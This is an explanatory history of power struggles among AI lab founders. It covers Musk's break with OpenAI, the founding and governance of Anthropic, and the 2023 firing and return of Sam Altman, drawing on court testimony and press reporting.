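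Musk wrote in the same email that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's counterclaims quote only the first half of this sentence, which makes him sound more grasping than he was. Still, the promise was weaker than it looked, because under his rules the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four directors of his own, Musk could have blocked every addition that would have cost him his majority. The other three directors could also have blocked additions, but that would have left him with his four-to-three majority.

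Two days after Musk's email, his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation meant to be the new OpenAI.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever nearly made their final commitment to accept. The next day, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email from both of them with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that they had been afraid to raise their concerns earlier because they did not want to lose either man as a partner.

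They wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a route to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he did not want such control, but during the negotiation they had come to believe that it was extremely important to him. For example, he had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one.

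Brockman and Sutskever were almost as critical of Altman in the email. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years distract them from the question of control.

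Musk answered within nine minutes. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, telling them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Within an hour, he withdrew his earlier offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

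Musk could later cite this reply to show that he had told them to stay a nonprofit, but OpenAI could respond that he had done so only after failing to get control of a for-profit.

### Two readings of Brockman's journal

In October, through Zilis, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to recruit its staff. They never agreed. In a journal entry of 6 November, which Musk's lawyers obtained and quoted in a court filing, Brockman considered what to do about the request.

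Musk reads the entry as close to a confession. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He wrote that if they claimed to be committed to the nonprofit and formed a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He called it "pretty morally bankrupt" "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

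OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds by quoting more of the entry. OpenAI argues that Brockman was explaining why they should refuse Musk's terms, since accepting them and then changing course would have been deceptive. The longer text supports this reading of the sentence about lying, which follows directly from "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". It also includes Sutskever's view that he could be happy in a nonprofit and his feeling that it would be immoral to push Musk out.

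OpenAI's reading fits another line less well. Brockman expected that, if they became a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI replies that the two men had shared their preference with Musk and his staff. But Brockman, writing for himself, evidently thought that Musk did not have the whole truth. The entry is good evidence that the founders were not fully candid in November 2017, but much weaker evidence that they planned to take the nonprofit, because they were still choosing between a company, a well-funded nonprofit and quitting to start something of their own.

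Musk's lawyers had also quoted him selectively, as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the September 2017 call notes that OpenAI then published, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a company of that kind, and he added that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Apart from who is in charge, OpenAI's present structure, a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation, resembles what he described.

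### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

After the for-profit talks ended, Musk suggested that OpenAI join Tesla. According to OpenAI, the move would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately and more each year after that. The other founders did not want to work at Tesla and worried that a carmaker's duty to its shareholders would conflict with their mission. In the same November entry, Brockman wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

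They looked for other funding and considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. OpenAI reports that Musk supported this in mid-January 2018. By the end of the month he had decided it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and the others had become less enthusiastic too.

On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI for Tesla the year before, sent him a chart of submissions to a leading AI conference. Google dominated the chart with 83 papers. Musk forwarded it to the OpenAI founders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that either things would change and he would become much more involved, or he would reduce his involvement to near zero and publicly distance himself.

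That night Karpathy argued for attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", with income from self-driving cars paying for AI. He thought progress came mostly from compute and data, and that Google could quickly copy anything OpenAI published and run it at a larger scale. OpenAI's open research might therefore be helping Google without getting anything in return. OpenAI could become a for-profit and build products, but he thought this would take a long time and distract it from research. Musk passed on Karpathy's argument and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

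In its counterclaims, OpenAI misdescribes Karpathy's email. It calls the merger a "for-profit pivot" that would use Tesla as a cash cow, but Karpathy presented the pivot as the alternative to Tesla and argued against it. The mistake matters a little because OpenAI later made roughly the pivot he advised against.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. He told them that he would pursue AGI at Tesla and that OpenAI should try to raise billions of dollars a year however it could. That December, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and had a 0% chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

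### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

Musk's departure removed OpenAI's main source of cash, but Altman told him in December 2018 that the lab had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk's donations over the years totaled less than half a percent of the $10 billion the founders thought they needed. His departure mattered at least as much because it ended the deadlock over control, so the other founders could design a company without him in charge.

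OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019. The new company could take money from investors but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Hoffman and Vinod Khosla's firm led the first round, which capped returns at 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman became the new company's chief executive.

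Musk saw a draft of the announcement and did not object. On the day it appeared, he asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI says that it offered him equity several times and that he declined.

Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year as part of a deal to supply OpenAI's computing. In 2016 it had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI promoted its products. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous. He did not want OpenAI to look like Microsoft's "marketing bitch", and Microsoft dropped the condition. By 2019 Musk had left, and OpenAI needed far more from Microsoft than discounted computing. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to train as the first GPT had in 2018.

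Musk's attitude hardened as OpenAI became valuable. In October 2022, after reading that investors might value the company at $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch" and that he had provided almost all of its early funding. Altman agreed that it felt bad and again offered Musk equity.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit that worked for the good of humanity, and Microsoft of helping them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor of his own AI company. Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

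Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because she considered it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for its stated purpose. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). At a hearing in January 2026, she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026)).

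The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April and lasted three weeks. Brockman gave the most vivid testimony on control, with his stories about the painting and the city on Mars. OpenAI had already published the Mars story in 2024, so repeating it under oath added little except that he could be punished for lying. The strongest evidence of what Musk demanded is still his own board proposal and the messages with Zilis, who was working for him.

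OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The other founders maintained that Musk had known of their plans all along, according to PBS. That argument was relevant both to whether he had sued in time and to whether he had been deceived.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the case, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding. The claim against Microsoft failed on the same ground (SFist, 2026). The 2019 emails, in which Musk read about the new company in advance and asked only for a disclaimer, probably weakened his case.

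OpenAI won the case, but The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They never decided whether Altman had made Musk a promise, whether the donations came with a binding purpose, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. The verdict also left open whether a donor can sue when a charity changes course, which Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, had called the threshold question in an interview with Fortune (2026).

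Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### The personal quarrel and the dispute over control

Much of the bitterness was personal. Two days before the trial, Musk approached the OpenAI founders about a settlement. The Ringer (2026) reports that when Brockman rebuffed him, Musk wrote that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. In an earlier exchange, Altman told Musk how much his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

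After the September 2017 email, Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages childish at times and needed ten days away to think. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they did not understand why the title mattered so much to him, and they took Musk's insistence on it as a sign that he wanted absolute control.

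Still, the dispute over who would control AGI was real. Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis their condition in August, before the worst of the quarrel, and they held to it in September even though they risked losing their largest donor. They offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, which people who mainly want money or position don't do. But they were late to act on principle. By their own account, they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug" while Altman refused to give way.

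The two sides' stated terms were fairly close. Musk said his control would end quickly, and the others could accept two or three years of it. But no contract could fully reassure them that he would give up control once AGI was near, so a dispute about principle became one about his character. OpenAI says he also startled them by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed succession. This is one side's recollection, published during a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, it would have made his promise much harder to believe.

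The quarrel explains why Musk left OpenAI better than it explains why he later founded a competing lab. When he left in 2018, he had the money to start one but chose to work through Tesla. He did not form xAI until March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT, which showed how large the market might be.

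## The departure from OpenAI that created Anthropic

Musk's exit in February 2018 left Altman as the leading figure at OpenAI, but the people around him did not all trust him or one another. Less than three years later, Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, quit with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in January 2021. Several of them had built GPT-3, the most capable language model at the time.

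The founders usually attribute their departure to a disagreement about safety. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that, while making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them good values. The group trusted one another and wanted to pursue both ideas. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment or because they disliked selling products. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was over how to do such things carefully and honestly.

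Altman biographer Keach Hagey and Berber Jin gave a messier account in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Their unnamed sources were current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They don't dispute that safety mattered, and The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that Hagey found plenty of evidence that it did. But Hagey and Jin also describe years of fighting over power and credit, much of it between Amodei and Greg Brockman.

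### From a group house to Altman's two promises

Brockman and Dario Amodei began as friends. Brockman knew Amodei's sister, Daniela, from the payments company Stripe, and in 2016 he often visited the San Francisco house that she shared with Dario and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on.

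One day that year, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it unwise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. They disagreed on principle, but only mildly, and Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later. Brockman decided only years afterwards that the disagreement had revealed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. By then Amodei was among the most outspoken people warning the public about AI.

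The first serious damage to Amodei's relationship with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever came in 2017, when Musk, still OpenAI's main funder, asked the two men for a spreadsheet listing every employee and each person's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. Though unrelated to AI safety, they turned him against Brockman and Sutskever for carrying out Musk's request, and he later cited the firings when arguing about who should run the lab.

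That autumn an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments to coordinate. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting. No other episode is so purely about principle. But OpenAI soon dropped the idea and Amodei stayed for three more years, so it can explain his departure only in combination with later events.

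After Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that neither of them would be in charge, and Altman promised. At a later meeting about reporting lines, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

Altman could technically have kept both promises, but a chief executive is unlikely to overrule two colleagues often if they can dismiss him, so Amodei had reason to feel misled. Brockman and Sutskever may have seen the right to fire Altman as a safeguard and a matter of principle, since they had just refused to let Musk hold power that nobody could take away. The dispute was about both power and whether Altman told different people different things.

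### The fight over the GPT project

OpenAI researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out, so Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, also told Brockman no. When Altman asked her to find a compromise, she offered to step down instead. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified at being used in his bosses' dispute. Altman and Brockman gave in.

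This was a power struggle, and Amodei won. Arguably, anyone worried about large language models should care who builds them, but the only reason Hagey and Jin report is personal.

The success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 raised Amodei's standing, and he wanted more recognition for it. He told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that he had not been invited to.

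Altman tried to settle the matter in November 2019. He made Amodei vice-president of research and emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei would agree "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". The email is better evidence than the recollections, because Altman wrote it at the time, before there was a split to explain. It is mostly about rank and credit, but the clause on denigrating projects suggests that Amodei was also arguing, rather harshly, with his colleagues about what research to do.

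### The last year at OpenAI

The settlement lasted a few months. Altman then called both Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela brought her in, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. When Altman denied having said it, the Amodeis started shouting at him. They concluded that Altman would lie to their faces. Altman may remember the scene differently.

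In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei, at length, of abusing her power by inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way. Altman had read the review in advance and called it "tough but fair". Amodei replied point by point, and the argument grew so bad that Brockman offered to withdraw his review. Nothing in the published account suggests that the procedures were about safety.

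By late 2020 a group had formed around Dario Amodei to start a company, and Daniela led the negotiations over their exit. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Amodei's demand to report to the board would have given him more power, making him nearly Altman's equal. It is also what a research chief would ask for on principle if he thought the chief executive could not be trusted with a dangerous technology. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for outside oversight on much the same grounds. But Amodei's terms concerned his boss and a colleague, and by this account he did not ask for a larger safety team or a slower release schedule.

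Amodei set out a principle in a long memo during his final weeks at OpenAI. The memo described two kinds of company. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI more broadly. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is the fullest statement of principle in this story, but he was already leaving when he wrote it, and it would have served equally well as a pitch for the new company.

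### How much of it was about safety

By a simple count of the disputes, power explains more of the departure than principle does. Only the 2016 debate, the plan to sell AGI and the memo were plainly about principle, and the fights of 2018 to 2020 were mostly about who ran what. But the count somewhat understates the role of principle. Anthropic had been telling the public about its principles for five years, so reporters looking for something new were bound to find the quarrels. Quiet disagreements about how to train a model also leave no scenes for anyone to describe later.

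Amodei's grievances, such as missing a meeting with Obama, also explain only his own departure and perhaps his sister's. The others must have shared his views, shared his distrust of Altman, or simply wanted to keep working with him. His circle at OpenAI was close enough to have a nickname, "the pandas", after the panda costume he wore to Daniela's wedding. Loyalty and conviction would each have led them to leave, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

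Distrust of the chief executive fits both accounts of the departure. Whether he keeps his word is a safety question for someone who expects the company to build AGI, but people also complain of broken promises after falling out with almost any boss.

Anthropic's conduct since then is mixed evidence about its founders' motives. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government barred it from defence business, and OpenAI signed a deal of its own. A company that cared about safety only as a brand would probably have found a way to agree. Yet Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, points out that Anthropic had recently dropped its commitment to hold back a new model unilaterally if it did not know how to make the model safe. Mowshowitz similarly concludes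 from the S-1 that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI. Neither point fits easily with the figure of 75% public good, though both may reflect the effects of competition more than what the founders believed in 2020.

The quarrel has not faded. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, Amodei wrote to his staff that its messaging was "mendacious" and that he had often seen such behaviour from Altman. He has called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump campaign group "evil" and compared OpenAI to a tobacco company. Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked the decision to put ads in a chatbot, "clearly dishonest". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian prime minister had the executives join hands, but Amodei and Altman touched elbows instead. Anthropic's staff describe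 their brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so the founders' account of their 2020 departure now also serves as marketing.

### Who paid for the new lab

Unlike DeepMind's founders, Amodei's group left with only their knowledge, but that was nearly everything a new lab needed. Tom Brown was lead author on the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the research on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as its size, data and compute grow. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, so OpenAI could not keep them from using their skills elsewhere.

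Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early backer of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, a $124 million investment announced in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Karnofsky's philanthropy, also invested. Anthropic announced another $580 million in April 2022, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then effective altruism's richest supporter.

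These investors had worried about AI for years, and they probably would not have given as much to a team that had left OpenAI only over job titles. The founders' principles, sincere or not, helped them raise capital that was not available to just any credible researcher.

Anthropic had already received FTX's investment when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the price as $884 million, but that figure probably covers only the larger of two sales.

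By then Anthropic needed far more money than philanthropists could supply. Google invested about $300 million in late 2022 and agreed in October 2023 to put in up to $2 billion. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Both companies also rented Anthropic the chips it trained on, so a good part of the money went back to them. Amazon's total commitment has since grown to as much as $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones, according to Augment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the exhibits to the S-1, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

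Two large, competing backers put Anthropic in a better position than DeepMind, which had only Google, or OpenAI, which for years relied on Microsoft. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, but they can still put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers. Semafor's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. With bills that large, Anthropic cannot easily decide to sell less.

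### Seven founders and one share

After the fight over equity at OpenAI, Anthropic's seven co-founders took roughly equal stakes. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah. None of them had co-founded OpenAI.

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it turned this partnership into a legal arrangement, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. New stock cannot dilute it. Each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up about 10% of Anthropic. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they could give away nearly all of it and still control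 the vote.

At least four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to outsiders, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle. Under Musk's 2017 proposal for OpenAI, a deadlock would have favoured him instead.

The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the founders' company for 90 days. Each founder may name a confidential, ranked list of successors, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). This could make the arrangement last much longer if successors count towards the three. When the share lapses, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*), so that a hostile buyer could not replace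 them all at once.

The second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no end date and holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trustees as independent of management and investors. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and none of the four made a career in AI. The fifth seat was empty because its holder had taken an executive job at Anthropic in August, which weakens the trust's claim to independence.

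On paper, the trust gives Amodei the kind of board he wanted to report to in 2020, one that the chief executive does not choose and that could presumably dismiss him. In practice, the trust's control has been weaker. Before the listing, the trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors, but loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, two of them the Amodeis, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

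The extent of the trust's power is also unclear. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block major decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust would probably have to act through its directors, and the founders and employees together can overrule it.

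All seven founders were still in the voting group when Anthropic filed to go public, almost six years after they started the company. OpenAI, which is five years older, has kept three of its eleven founders. Anthropic's founders chose one another after years of working together and a bad experience with other partners, which probably helped keep them at the company. Money probably helped too, since each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing.

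It is somewhat unclear whether Ben Mann counts as a founder. He helped build GPT-3, left OpenAI with the others and has been at Anthropic since it began. The company called him a co-founder as recently as 14 October, but twelve days later a footnote in its S-1 described him as "often referred to as a co-founder" and excluded him from the voting group. Anthropic told the San Francisco Standard that his role had not changed and that the title was still fair. Nothing suggests a quarrel, and Amodei had spoken of seven co-founders in 2024. The footnote is still awkward for Anthropic because Amodei, its chief executive, once felt that OpenAI gave him too little credit.

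The rules are designed for disputes among the founders and pressure from investors. They do much less about departures like the one that created Anthropic, in which a group of senior employees lost faith in OpenAI's leaders. Anthropic's researchers have no vote on the Class F share. If some of them came to distrust the seven founders as Amodei's group distrusted Altman, they could leave in the same way, and they would probably find it easier than Amodei's group did to raise their first $124 million.

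## The firing of Sam Altman and the two labs that followed

On 17 November 2023, almost three years after Amodei's group left, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had written the case against him, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of the evidence. Both had stayed at OpenAI when Amodei quit, but their complaint was much like his, that Altman told different people different things. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever and Murati both left in 2024 and founded their own labs.

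The best evidence about the crisis is the testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, especially a deposition that Sutskever gave in October 2025. He had financial reasons to go easy on OpenAI. His shares in it were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His testimony against Altman therefore deserves more weight than the same claims from Musk.

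### The 52-page memo

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. By the autumn of 2023 six remained: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the independents could form a majority.

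Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

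Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about the memo, he conceded that he had also relied on her word for much else in it. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever had also accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but he had not spoken to the colleague and did not know whether the review took place. Asked why he had not talked to the people named in the memo, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

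The memo was weak as an investigation, but some of its claims have better support. Sutskever knew firsthand that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati has since testified herself. In a recording that the jury watched in May 2026, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She was running a competitor by then, but her screenshots predate it.

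Sutskever's memo also covered the quarrels that preceded Anthropic's founding. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair and wanted Altman to refuse them outright. Amodei, who was on the other side of that dispute, also complained that Altman would not give a straight answer.

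### The directors' own reasons

The independent directors had grievances of their own, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, describes several. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned it had approved only one. He did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

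*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports another complaint Toner made in May 2024, that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT was released, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is hardly neutral, but Toner has no such tie and her account agrees with Zilis's.

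Toner testified that the board had no single reason for the firing. She described a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Two of the known complaints concern safety reviews, but in both the directors objected less to the risk from GPT-4 than to Altman's account of what the committee had approved. A part-time board gets most of its information from the chief executive, so it can't oversee much if it doubts that information.

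The majority against Altman was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed it with Altman and at one point supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

### Five days in November

The board voted to fire Altman on 16 November and announced the decision the next day, naming Murati interim chief executive. The directors were reluctant to explain what Altman had done. Sutskever seriously misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way. At one meeting, Murati and the other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within thirty minutes.

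The executives also argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought OpenAI's situation was nothing like that.

Murati's role is the hardest to explain. She had supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever testified that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Yet she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that after the firing she feared the company would collapse. She may have wanted the directors to restrain Altman without firing him, or she may have changed her mind when she saw the reaction.

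Microsoft then offered to take Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever testified that he was trying to save the company. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried that weekend about losing his shares, and he said no.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing, so anyone who moved could expect to continue similar work on similar machines. OpenAI's employees had somewhere to go within a weekend, while DeepMind's founders had spent years looking for the $5 billion they thought a walk-out would cost. If the employees left, OpenAI's board would have legal control of a company with almost no staff.

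Altman returned five days after the firing. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Altman's answers and the outside review

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman criticised how the board had handled his removal and blamed "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. These general denials don't settle what he told the board about the GPT-4 approvals.

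After Altman's return, a committee of the new board, made up of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not to worries about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

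OpenAI treated this as vindication, but the summary does not say whether Altman misled anyone. The committee also had little practical freedom to decide against him, since nearly every employee had just threatened to leave if he left. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation. He did say the firing process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

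### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

That weekend, the board discussed putting OpenAI under the leadership of people who had left it in 2020. Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one of their colleagues. The Anthropic group was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the plan. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner.

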